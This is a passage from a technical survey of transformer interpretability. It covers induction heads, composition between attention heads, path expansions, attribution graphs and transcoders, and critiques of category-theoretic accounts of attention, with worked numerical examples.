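In the sequence A B … A, a model can predict that B comes next because B followed A earlier. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models do this with heads in different layers. They call the second-layer heads induction heads.

In this example, the sequence is A B C A, and the stream has one set of entries for the current token and another for the previous token. The mechanism has three steps.

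1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the second set of entries. Position 2 now holds "B, preceded by A".
2. A second-layer head forms its query from the current token and its keys from the entries that the first head filled. At position 4 the query is A, and it matches the key at position 2.
3. The second head's output-value matrix copies the current token at the position it attends to, which is B, and so raises B's score as the next token.

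If a match scores 5 after scaling and everything else scores 0, the weights at position 4 are as follows.

| Position | Token | Written by the first head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Without the first head, all four scores are 0 and each position gets a weight of 0.25. Since A occurs twice, the second head would then favour A over B. A one-layer model has no earlier head to shift the keys, so its copying heads can only attend to generally plausible tokens.

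The mechanism needs only repetition, so it should work even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. The relevant products of weight matrices also had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that match or copy tokens.

### Three kinds of composition

In the induction mechanism, the first head affects the second head's keys. A head can also affect a later head's queries or values, so there are three kinds of composition.

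| Kind | What the earlier head h changes in the later head g | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the queries, and so where g looks from a given position | W_OV^h W_QK^g |
| K-composition | the keys, and so which positions g finds | W_OV^h (W_QK^g)ᵀ |
| V-composition | the values, and so what g moves | W_OV^h W_OV^g |

Only V-composition produces virtual heads. Q- and K-composition change the attention patterns, so they do not appear in the path expansion of the output, which treats those patterns as fixed. The second layer's scores have a separate expansion, because X₁W_QK X₁ᵀ is also a product of sums. If the first layer has 12 heads, the scores of each second-layer head are a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms, and the softmax acts on that sum.

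Elhage and colleagues measure composition by dividing the Frobenius norm of the product in the table by the norms of its two factors. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 0 if head g reads none of the directions that head h writes to, and it can't exceed 1. They then subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Because the score uses only the weights, it doesn't show whether the model uses the connection on any ordinary text.

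The only notable composition in their first published diagram was K-composition with a single first-layer head. They later found that their software had reordered the matrix products, which doesn't affect eigenvalues but can change this norm. The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition, and also shows two of the induction heads using the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

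A separate experiment supports the finding about virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and removed all terms that pass through two heads, which had little effect on the model's accuracy. They suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models. The score is still in use. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applies its formula to relations between heads more generally, and proposes another measure that compares the subspaces of the heads' weights.

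### Too many paths to read

At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through one of H heads, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, there are 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths. A program that examined a million paths a second would need about nine months. This count includes only the paths to the output and takes every attention pattern as given.

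Single terms can also be large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the expanded output-value matrix of one head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression or a database, where no part of the algorithm is mysterious but nobody can keep all of it in mind. Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already has the needed effect, and two large terms may cancel.

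The expansion holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, so its completeness is no evidence that it explains anything. The explanation of induction depended on a few terms in the trained model being large and having a recognisable pattern, which the algebra does not guarantee.

Feedforward blocks cause a different problem, because a neuron's output is not a sum over the paths that feed it. Suppose two paths bring 3 and −2 to a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they give an output of 1, but separately they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. One can still expand everything up to the neuron's input, and in the last layer also its effect on the final scores. Between successive blocks, the expansion has to stop at each neuron. Elhage and colleagues count about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters in these blocks.

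Normalisation is easier to handle. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the learned rescaling and shift can merge with neighbouring matrices. Only the division by the standard deviation is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the vector. If researchers freeze the divisor too, every path through the normalisation step is multiplied by the same constant. But the constants differ between layers and positions, which makes it hard to compare paths through different layers.

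### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced circuits through the feedforward blocks by replacing them with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs from millions of features, only about a hundred of which are active at any token. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "the name of a US state". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the blocks' outputs at that layer and all later ones.

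To build an attribution graph for a prompt, researchers add error terms that correct the transcoder's mistakes, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The modified model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another's input is linear. The graph records these effects, with tokens, active features, error terms and possible next tokens as its nodes. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a sum over all paths to the target through attention heads and the residual stream. Each edge therefore combines a group of terms from a path expansion, without anyone having to list them individually.

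The exact match comes from the error terms, so it says little about the quality of the features. Ameisen and colleagues report several more informative measurements:

- Without error terms or frozen patterns, the substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.
- The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.
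- In one example graph, 61% of the influence of the input tokens on the output ran through features alone, without passing an error term. This is the replacement score. With a separate transcoder for each layer, it was 37%.
- A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the real model.
- One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the frozen model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

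The last two results suggest that the graphs are fairly useful for forming hypotheses about nearby effects but unreliable for effects many layers away. Later improvements to the transcoders have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways of choosing which features are active, and its best method beats a per-layer choice by 0.04 on the replacement score, averaged over 100 prompts.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) casts doubt on the replacement score because the score does not measure how well the substitute works as a whole model. When tested as whole models, transcoders distorted the next-token probabilities substantially more than substitutes built from the model's own neurons, even though some of the neuron-based substitutes had a larger reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better than neurons on all their metrics, but for that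 comparison they simply set weakly active neurons to zero.

### Explaining the frozen patterns

Freezing the attention patterns also removes part of what researchers want to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a kind of step backward, since the 2021 analysis could explain induction in a two-layer model. Researchers still use graphs with frozen patterns, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

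*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after *Circuit Tracing*, returns to the query-key matrix. The researchers write the stream at each position as a sum of features plus an error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. If a hundred features are active on each side, one score has 10,000 such terms, and the researchers look at the largest ones.

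Kamath and colleagues also want to know which heads carry each edge. The number of paths through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, as in the count above. They avoid this by describing the residual stream in terms of features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, but they lose the exact linearity that transcoders provide across feedforward blocks.

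In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers found heads that carry "the last token was Aunt" to the word "Sally", much as in the two-layer model. But the later heads attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, rather than only matching one "Aunt" with another. To test this, the researchers selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the keys those heads computed at "Sally". Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

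The method explains scores, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. When the first vector in the three-token head changed to (2, 0), the third position's score stayed at 3, but its weight fell from 0.576 to 0.306. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. They don't report how much of Haiku's attention their method accounts for. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits scores into components, and it reports how much of a score the identified features leave unexplained.

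*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads in Haiku on a broad range of text. One induction head works on rhyme. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because its query-key matrix matches the vowel sound, and its output-value matrix then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. The paper also traced a case of K-composition, in which a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that word, and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, so the mismatch accounts for only part of the original value.

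Other heads were harder to summarise. One head, known for tracking line width, also links the pieces of long words and joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776. It joins year tokens strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit found by testing one year after another. Neither the attention patterns nor the breakdown into features had revealed it. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, which also applies to the label "induction head".

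Some researchers replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention into many small units, few of which are active at once, and combines them with transcoders. In a two-layer model, this method recovered the induction circuit but nothing more complex, which the paper attributes to the model's limited abilities. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built such a replacement for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs from it that include the reasons for each attention step, but gives no error figures.

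Researchers can also change the model so that fewer paths matter. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections. In the resulting model, 90% of the attribution between features could be accounted for with 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. These shorter explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same answers through other paths.

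## Attention as a parametric map

In the path expansion, a model's weights are fixed numbers. Programmers more often treat weights as an input, because training changes the weights but not the code. Para is a construction in category theory that treats weights and data as separate kinds of input. Crescenzi traces it to a simplified version that Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras introduced in 2019. Para has since become the basis of a proposed theory of all neural network architectures and of an attempt to describe attention and its circuits.

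### Weights as a separate input

An arrow from X to Y in Para is a pair (P, f), where P is a space of parameters and f maps a parameter setting p and an input x to an output f(p, x) in Y. For the V box of the three-token head, P is the space of 2 × 2 matrices, X and Y are both ℝ², and f multiplies the vector by the matrix. The matrix that swaps the vector's two entries is one point of P.

The composite of two parametric maps has the parameters of both. If (P, f) goes from X to Y and (Q, g) goes from Y to Z, the composite has parameter space Q × P and computes g(q, f(p, x)). V followed by O therefore has eight parameters, four from each matrix. In string diagrams for Para, data wires run horizontally and parameter wires enter vertically.

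Para also has arrows between arrows, called reparameterisations, which make it a 2-category. A reparameterisation from (P, f) to (P′, f′) is a function r from P′ to P such that f′(p′, x) = f(r(p′), x) for every p′ and x. In other words, f′ uses r to convert the new parameters into old ones and then applies f.

Reparameterisations express weight sharing. The diagram of the three-token head contains three K boxes. If each had its own matrix, they would have 12 parameters in total. The copy map r(p) = (p, p, p) gives all three boxes the same matrix, which leaves four parameters.

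The merged query-key matrix is another example. Suppose (P, f) computes a head's scores from W_QK. Composing f with r(W_Q, W_K) = W_Q W_Kᵀ on the parameters gives the usual version with separate matrices. At the sizes of the 2017 base model, r maps 65,536 parameters to 262,144, but its output has rank at most 64, so the separate version can express fewer functions than the merged one.

Para can also represent a trained network. A function from a one-point space to P selects a single setting of the weights, and reparameterising along it gives a network with no free parameters. But every point of P has such a function, including random initialisations, and Para does not distinguish the weights reached by training from any others.

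### A theory of all architectures

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a general theory of deep learning has to connect two ways of describing a network, by the constraints it must satisfy and by the tensor operations it performs. They argue that Para, together with some standard category theory, can connect the two, and they call this approach categorical deep learning.

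The best-known work on constraints is geometric deep learning, in which researchers look for equivariant layers. A layer f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every symmetry g. If the symmetries are shifts of an image, the equivariant linear layers are the convolutions used in image recognition. But symmetries form a group, so each one can be undone, whereas many algorithms can't be undone because they discard information. For example, a program that searches for the shortest path discards the longer ones.

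Gavranović and colleagues generalise equivariance using endofunctors, functors from a category to itself. An algebra for an endofunctor F is an object A with an arrow from F(A) to A. A homomorphism from A to another algebra B is an arrow from A to B for which the two composite arrows from F(A) to B, one through A and the other through F(B), are equal. If F(X) = G × X for a group G, the arrow from G × A to A applies a symmetry to a data point, and the homomorphisms are the equivariant maps.

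Other endofunctors lead to other architectures. Take F(X) = 1 + A × X, whose elements are either a marker for "empty" or a pair of an item from A and an element of X. Lists of items form an algebra for this F, since one can start with the empty list and put items at the front. Any other algebra X consists of a starting value r₀ and a step r₁. A homomorphism f from lists to X must satisfy two equations:

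f(empty list) = r₀

f(item h, then list t) = r₁(h, f(t))

Exactly one function satisfies them. It processes the list from back to front, one item at a time, and keeps its running result in X. This is a recurrent network with X as its memory. With r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = wh + us, where w = 1 and u = 0.5, the list (3, 5) first gives 5 and then 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5.

So far the step has had fixed weights. In Para it has a parameter space P, here the pairs (w, u), and composing the step with itself n times collects n copies of P. A recurrent network uses the same weights at each step, so the copies have to be tied. Gavranović and colleagues do this with lax algebras, in which a square need only commute up to a reparameterisation. For the algebras they consider, they prove that these reparameterisations have the structure of copying and deleting, so weight sharing across steps follows from the definition.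 The same construction gives recursive networks when applied to trees, and several other kinds of recurrent network when applied to automata.

The derivation fixes only the order of operations and the sharing of weights. The step r₁ can be any function of the right type, so a recurrent network that has learned grammar and one that produces noise satisfy the same equations. The paper reports no experiments. Gavranović and colleagues describe some of their larger aims as hopes, including networks that learn only well-typed programs and a way to specify which arguments a network may use to reach a conclusion.

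The paper mentions attention only as a known case of equivariance under permutations of the inputs, and does not derive it. This constraint is weak, because a layer that gives every token the same average also satisfies it.

Treating the input as a list describes only part of attention. For a single fixed query, softmax attention is exactly the kind of recurrent computation described above. Its memory holds the two running totals of the streaming algorithm, and it ends with a division. But each token has its own query, so processing a new token requires every earlier key and value, and the layer's memory has to grow with the text.

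A year later, some of the same researchers asked whether categorical deep learning is as clean as it had looked. Their main objection, in *Tensor Species*, a set of slides for mathematicians (Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues, 2025), concerns memory. An ordinary program can store an ordering of ten items in about 34 bits. A network that represents the choice as a vector with one entry per possible ordering needs 3,628,800 entries. Data structures that need little memory in classical programming can therefore need too much in a neural network, so carrying over ideas from programming isn't enough.

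They call attention "the big problem" and say that nobody seems to know a good purely algebraic theory of it. They split it into matching queries with keys, turning the matches into a selection, and using the selection to pick values. Matching and picking are sums of products, which they can describe algebraically. The selection step is the softmax. They observe that softmax gives the most uncertain weighting among all those with the same average score, and they end by asking their audience why anyone should want the most uncertain one.

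### Attention with linear maps only

O'Neill had proposed a categorical account of attention a month earlier. His paper uses a version of Para built from vector spaces and linear maps, and it combines parameters and data with the tensor product P ⊗ X instead of the set of pairs P × X. A linear map out of P ⊗ X corresponds to a function of weights and data that is linear in each when the other is fixed, such as multiplication of a vector by a weight matrix.

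O'Neill claims that attention in this setting is a parametric map and an endofunctor, and that stacking layers gives a free monad. He also makes claims about positional encodings, permutations and circuits. Unless credited to O'Neill or someone else, the objections below come from checking his steps against the definitions and the three-token head, not from published criticism.

O'Neill's parametric map takes the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V and the tokens, and returns all queries, keys and values. This works if the output lists the three results side by side, which gives 18 numbers for the three-token head. The theorem instead uses a tensor product of the three output spaces, which has 216 dimensions, and the natural way to put a triple into it is cubic in the tokens. O'Neill mentions the side-by-side version as an alternative. Neither version includes the step where tokens receive information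 from one another.

A score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the tokens, so doubling a vector in the three-token head quadrupled its score with itself. The scores are therefore not a linear function on P ⊗ X, although O'Neill treats them as one later in the paper. One can make the score linear in x ⊗ x, but the map from x to x ⊗ x is a form of copying and isn't linear either. O'Neill points out that his tensor products exclude copying.

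The tensor product also makes parameter counts multiply under composition instead of adding. In ordinary Para, composing a head's value and output matrices at the 2017 sizes gives 32,768 + 32,768 = 65,536 parameters. Under O'Neill's rule, the composite's parameter space has 32,768 × 32,768 dimensions, or about 1.07 billion. Most points in that space don't correspond to any single pair of matrices. Layers can't share weights under this rule, because applying the same matrix twice is quadratic in its entries, but positions and parallel heads still can.

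### Endofunctors and stacked layers

An endofunctor F on vector spaces must assign a space F(X) to every space X, and a linear map from F(X) to F(X′) to every linear map f from X to X′. O'Neill takes F(X) to be the space of queries, keys and values. His F(f) applies f to the tokens and then computes the queries, keys and values of the result. The domain of F(f) is therefore the space of parameters and tokens, which has 12 × 6 = 72 dimensions for the three-token head, rather than F(X), which has 216 (or 18).

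F isn't a functor. If f is the identity, F(f) computes the projections, whereas a functor would return the identity. The proof that F preserves composition also fails, because F(g) can't take the output of F(f) as its input. The underlying mistake seems to be treating an attention layer, which is a map from one particular space to itself, as an endofunctor, which acts on all spaces and all maps at once.

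The claim about stacked layers depends on F. A monad is an endofunctor T with a natural transformation from the identity to T and another from T∘T to T, subject to some equations. The free monad on F is the most general monad that contains F. O'Neill constructs it as the limit (technically a colimit) of the chain

X → F(X) → F(F(X)) → …

in which every arrow adds a layer. The chain needs a natural map from X to F(X), and O'Neill refers to "the usual composition embedding" without giving one. Gavranović and colleagues avoid the problem in their own construction of free monads by replacing F(X) with F(X) + X, so that an element may also stay where it is.

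Even with the missing map, the chain would repeat the same F forever, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with its own weights.

### Positions and permutations

O'Neill first considers additive positional encodings, in which the vector for position m + n is the sum of the vectors for m and n. He shows that adding these vectors to the tokens gives a monoid action, meaning that a shift by m followed by a shift by n equals a shift by m + n. For positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, however, additivity forces the vector for position m to be m times the vector for position 1, so all the encodings lie on one line. O'Neill accepts that real transformers don't use such a scheme.

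He makes a bolder claim about the sine and cosine encoding p of the original transformer. An encoding is injective if it gives different vectors to different positions. He argues that if the vectors of p span their space, then for every injective encoding q, exactly one linear map takes p to q.

Two dimensions are enough to test this. There, the encoding of position i is pᵢ = (sin i, cos i), with angles in radians:

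- p₀ = (0, 1)
- p₁ = (0.841, 0.540)
- p₂ = (0.909, −0.416)

These vectors span the plane, and they satisfy p₂ = 2cos(1)p₁ − p₀. A linear map preserves this relation, so any encoding q it produces must satisfy q₂ = 2cos(1)q₁ − q₀. The encoding qᵢ = i is injective and even strictly additive, but no linear map takes p to it, because q₂ is 2 and 2cos(1)q₁ − q₀ is about 1.08.

If the vectors span the space, there is at most one such map. A map exists in every case only if the vectors are also linearly independent, which limits a 512-entry encoding to 512 positions. O'Neill acknowledges in an appendix that the property may hold only for certain finite sets of positions. For such a set, any linearly independent vectors have the property, including random ones, so it is not specific to sines and cosines.

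Sinusoidal encodings have an algebraic structure based on rotation. The angle-addition formulas give a single matrix that takes each encoding pᵢ to the next, pᵢ₊₁. The powers of this matrix form a monoid action by linear maps, so a shift by three positions is the same rotation from any starting position. O'Neill looked for an action by translations instead and concluded that the encodings don't act linearly.

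O'Neill's result about permutations is correct. Reordering the tokens before computing queries, keys and values gives the same queries, keys and values in the new order. The proof would work for any function that acts on each token separately. O'Neill adds that only the later nonlinear operations, such as the softmax, can break this symmetry, but the softmax preserves it.

Let Π be the matrix that reorders the tokens. Replacing X by ΠX turns the score matrix S into ΠSΠᵀ. Reordering the entries of a row reorders its softmax in the same way, so the attention weights A become ΠAΠᵀ. The output is then ΠAΠᵀΠXW_OV = ΠAXW_OV, which is the old output in the new order. An attention layer without a mask is therefore equivariant under reordering of the tokens. Dudzik and colleagues identify the causal mask as the only part of a language model's computation that breaks this symmetry.

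The three-token head shows the difference when the first two tokens change places.

| Token | No mask, either order | Mask, original order | Mask, first two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.554, 0.892) | (0, 1) | (0.196, 0.804) |
| (0, 1) | (0.802, 0.599) | (0.670, 0.330) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.716, 0.860) | (0.716, 0.860) | (0.716, 0.860) |

In a model without a mask, any behaviour that depends on word order must get its information about order from the positional encodings, whatever the weights are. A masked model can also get this information from the mask. Swapping the first two tokens changes their vectors after one masked layer, so a second layer can respond to their order at position 3 even if the model has no positional encodings.

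### Circuits as composites

O'Neill's last claim, the most important for interpretability, is that the circuits of Elhage and colleagues correspond precisely to composites of parametric maps. This would give circuit analysis a rigorous basis. He describes the query-key circuit as an arrow from the tokens to an n × n array of scores, and the output-value circuit as an arrow from the tokens to new vectors. His diagram of an attention head joins the two in sequence, with the query-key circuit first.

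They don't fit together. In the three-token head, the query-key map returns nine scores and the output-value map expects three vectors, or six numbers. In the actual head, neither circuit feeds the other. Both receive a copy of the tokens, and a further operation uses the attention weights to average the vectors from the output-value side. That requires a copy at the start and a multiplication of two data-dependent quantities at the end, and O'Neill's category has neither. (In the opposite order the types do match, but the composite then computes scores from the output-value map's results, which is something a later head might do.)

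Part of the correspondence holds if the attention patterns A are fixed. A head's contribution AXW_VW_O is then linear in the tokens, and composing two such contributions gives a virtual head of the path expansion. These virtual heads are composites in O'Neill's setting, and they can be added together, as in the residual stream.

This part does not cover induction, which depends on K-composition. In K-composition, the first head changes the keys of the second, and frozen patterns leave out that change. O'Neill instead proposes a reparameterisation that passes the first layer's output into the second layer's parameter space. But a reparameterisation maps parameters to parameters, and the first layer's output depends on the text, so it has to enter the second layer as data, through ordinary composition.

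### Smooth maps with copying

O'Neill recognises that softmax and normalisation need a larger category, and suggests several, including smooth manifolds, convex sets and probability spaces. The simple category of real vector spaces and smooth functions is enough, and Gavranović and colleagues give the example of Para built on it, with pairs P × X in place of tensor products. Copying, dot products and softmax are all smooth, so a complete attention head is an arrow in this version of Para. The original feedforward block is not, because replacing negative numbers with zero creates a kink, but smooth substitutes such as GELU are common.

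Much of O'Neill's programme then holds in a corrected form. The whole head is a parametric map, and copying makes weight sharing between layers possible again. A circuit such as induction becomes a valid composite of copying, matching, softmax and averaging. Without a mask, the permutation symmetry applies to the full layer. The claim about sinusoidal encodings is still false because it requires exactly one smooth map from one injective encoding to another, and for any finite set of positions there are many.

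The free monad construction can also be repaired by using a different endofunctor. Let P be the parameter space of one layer and take F(X) = P × X. This is an endofunctor, and an algebra for it is a function from P × X to X. A layer with equal input and output sizes is such a function. The free monad on F, by the formula Gavranović and colleagues give, sends a set Z to the set of pairs of a finite list of parameter settings and an element of Z. The corresponding algebra on X takes a list (p₁, …, pₙ) and an input, and runs n layers with those weights. The construction therefore covers stacks of any finite depth with different weights in each layer, but it applies equally to any network made of layers of equal shape, with or without attention.

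The path expansion relies on the fact that a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of the separate results. Smooth functions don't generally have this property, so moving to smooth maps to include softmax means that a model no longer splits into paths. Freezing the attention weights restores the split but can give a wrong answer. When the first vector of the three-token head changed to (2, 0), the frozen head returned (0.716, 1.144) instead of (0.380, 1.546). Para built on smooth maps contains the function that gives the right answer, but it also contains every other smooth function, and it doesn't break the result into parts that an analyst could inspect.

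Reparameterisations are more useful in practice because they show which properties of the weights are also properties of the function. Multiplying a head's W_Q by any invertible matrix M and its W_K by the transposed inverse of M leaves the product W_QK unchanged. For a head of width 64, this gives a 4,096-dimensional family of weights with identical attention scores. An explanation that refers to the size of W_K or to one entry of a key vector can change within this family even though the head's behaviour does not. Elhage and colleagues had already reached this conclusion with matrix algebra, and their composition scores do not change under reparameterisation because they use only the products W_QK and W_OV.

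Neither O'Neill nor Gavranović and colleagues apply Para to a trained model. A two-layer transformer that performs induction and a randomly initialised copy of it are two points in the same parameter space. To tell them apart, an analyst still has to look at the weights or run the models.

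## Attention described by toposes and Kan extensions

Para describes a trained transformer and a random one in the same way, but other researchers have drawn larger conclusions from category theory. In *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2024) conclude that transformers are "higher-order reasoners" and that feedforward networks are not. They report no experiments. Sridhar Mahadevan, a computer scientist at Adobe Research and the University of Massachusetts, describes attention in terms of Kan extensions, a general way of extending partial data. He has built new architectures from this description, trained them and compared them with ordinary transformers.

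### Piecewise linear networks and attention

Villani and McBurney start from ReLU networks, which are feedforward networks that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the network multiplies the input x by a fixed matrix α and adds a fixed vector β. A trained network can therefore be written as a list of statements of the form "for inputs in this region, the output is αx + β". Villani and McBurney expect this to make the network easier to explain, but the list, which depends on the trained weights, can be very long. Fifty neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of active and inactive neurons.

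Attention is not piecewise linear. If the first vector in the three-token head is (t, 0), the first entry of the head's output at position 3 is 0.912, 0.716, 0.380 and 0.130 for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. These values lie on a smooth curve with no straight segment, so no finite list of linear rules reproduces it.

Villani and McBurney split attention into two steps, "choose" and "eval". The choose step computes the attention weights from the tokens and returns a linear map. The eval step applies that map to the same tokens, averaging their values with those weights. Elhage and colleagues in effect held the result of the choose step fixed when they froze attention patterns.

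### From a topos to "higher-order reasoners"

A pretopos is a category in which one can form pairs, disjoint unions, solution sets of equations and quotients, much as with sets. A topos also has an object of truth values and, for any two objects, a function space, which is an object representing all arrows from one to the other. Countable sets form a pretopos but not a topos, because there are uncountably many functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1}.

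1. ReLU networks are arrows in PL, the category of piecewise linear functions, which is a pretopos.
2. Attention includes the choose step, whose output is itself a network layer.
3. The choose step needs a function space to map into. PL has none, but its "free cocompletion" does. The objects of this larger category are presheaves, which assign a set to every object of PL and a function to every arrow, with directions reversed. It is a topos.
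4. A pretopos has a first-order internal logic. A topos has a higher-order one, which can also quantify over properties and functions.
5. Feedforward networks therefore use first-order logic, and transformers are higher-order reasoners.

The objections below come from checking these steps against the definitions, not from published criticism.

The theorem in the paper proves only that transformers belong to the topos, and ReLU networks belong to it too, since it contains all of PL. The abstract says that transformers "necessarily" belong there, but after the proof Villani and McBurney write only that the decomposition "suggests the need" for function spaces. Splitting a function into choose and eval doesn't establish that need. For example, one can compute x + y by choosing the function "add x" and applying it to y, but addition is still linear.

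We also learn little about attention from its membership in the topos. If the input is one of the original spaces of PL, softmax attention is missing from the topos, because the completion adds no new arrows between the original objects. Villani and McBurney instead use a constant presheaf as the input of the choose step. It keeps the points of the input space but not the information about which points are close together. Every function on those points then gives an arrow, including softmax attention and a function that assigns an arbitrary number to each input.

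The last step conflates the internal logic of a category with the reasoning of a system described in it. The internal logic is a language in which mathematicians prove things about the category's objects and arrows. For example, the category of sets is a topos, and a thermostat computes an arrow in it, from temperatures to "on" and "off", but that doesn't make the thermostat a higher-order reasoner. Villani and McBurney draw their own first diagrams of ReLU layers in this same category.

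The same problem arises when the weights change. With W_K set to zero, the three-token head takes a plain average of its values, which is a linear operation. By the paper's standard, this head would be first-order even though its architecture hasn't changed.

Villani and McBurney illustrate the difference in reasoning with a function that equals x² for positive x and −x otherwise. They say that a standard network learns one function defined in pieces, whereas a transformer can learn two functions and a rule for selecting between them. Both descriptions give the same output for every x, so researchers would have to intervene on a trained model's internal values to find out whether it selects between two functions.

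In the ICML tutorial *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers*, Mahadevan (2026) likewise states that large language models form a topos, with commuting squares as arrows. Functions and commuting squares do form a topos, but its objects include every function between sets, not only language models.

### Logics defined by what a transformer can recognise

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys other work that places transformers in a logic by asking which sets of strings they can recognise. A transformer accepts a string if a weighted sum of the entries in its final vector is positive. Because softmax is hard to analyse, many theorems use a simpler rule instead. Unique hard attention gives all the weight to the leftmost position with the highest score, and average hard attention divides the weight equally among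 all positions with the highest score. The rules give these weights when applied to position 3 of the three-token head.

| Attention | Scores 2, 1, 3 | Scores 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.284, 0.140, 0.576 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Unique hard | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average hard | 0, 0, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

Transformers can recognise exactly the languages that first-order logic defines if they use unique hard attention, a mask that hides the current and later positions, and no positional encodings. One such language is the set of strings in which every "a" has a "b" somewhere after it. First-order formulas can quantify over positions but not over sets of positions.

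Positional encodings add some power, but unique hard attention transformers still stay strictly within AC⁰, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length. The proof bounds the number of possible vectors. After a layer of unique hard attention, the vector at a position depends only on the previous vectors at that position and one other, so m possible vectors before the layer become at most about m² after it. For strings of length n, the count starts at about n and grows to at most about n², then n⁴. With a fixed number of layers it stays polynomial in n, so a few bits identify each vector and a shallow circuit can look up the results.

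Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's. It is not in AC⁰, so no choice of weights lets a transformer with unique hard attention solve it for strings of every length. A formula can define parity if it can quantify over sets of positions, because it can then use a set that contains every second a. In this literature, "higher-order" therefore has a testable meaning, and transformers with unique hard attention are not higher-order in that sense.

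The theorem doesn't carry over to softmax. AC⁰ also excludes majority, the problem of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, but one softmax head can solve it. If every a has the value 1, every b has the value −1, and all scores are zero, the head returns the average value, which is positive exactly when the a's outnumber the b's. Average hard attention gives the same result, and Lin and Barcelo connect it to a temporal logic with counting and to TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits can also compute majority.

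Precision also matters, because for 501 a's and 500 b's the average is about 0.001, which rounds to zero on a computer that stores numbers in steps of 1/256. Lin and Barcelo assume unlimited precision for simplicity, and say that the results they present also hold if the number of bits grows polynomially with the input length. They exclude chain of thought, in which the model reads its own earlier output, because it makes transformers as powerful as any computer.

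Unlike the topos argument, these theorems can refute an explanation. If somebody claims to have found an exact parity algorithm in a transformer with unique hard attention, the claim must be false for inputs of some length. But the theorems cover all possible weights, and Lin and Barcelo distinguish what a transformer can express from what it can learn through training.

### What a colimit captures on three tokens

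Mahadevan's account is based on colimits, which glue objects together. Suppose one address book contains Ann and Bob, another contains Bob and Cy, and both entries for Bob refer to the same person. The colimit is the merged book with Ann, Bob and Cy. Any labelling of the two books' entries that gives Bob the same label in both determines exactly one labelling of the merged book. In the category of numbers with their usual order, the colimit of 2, 1 and 3 is their maximum, 3.

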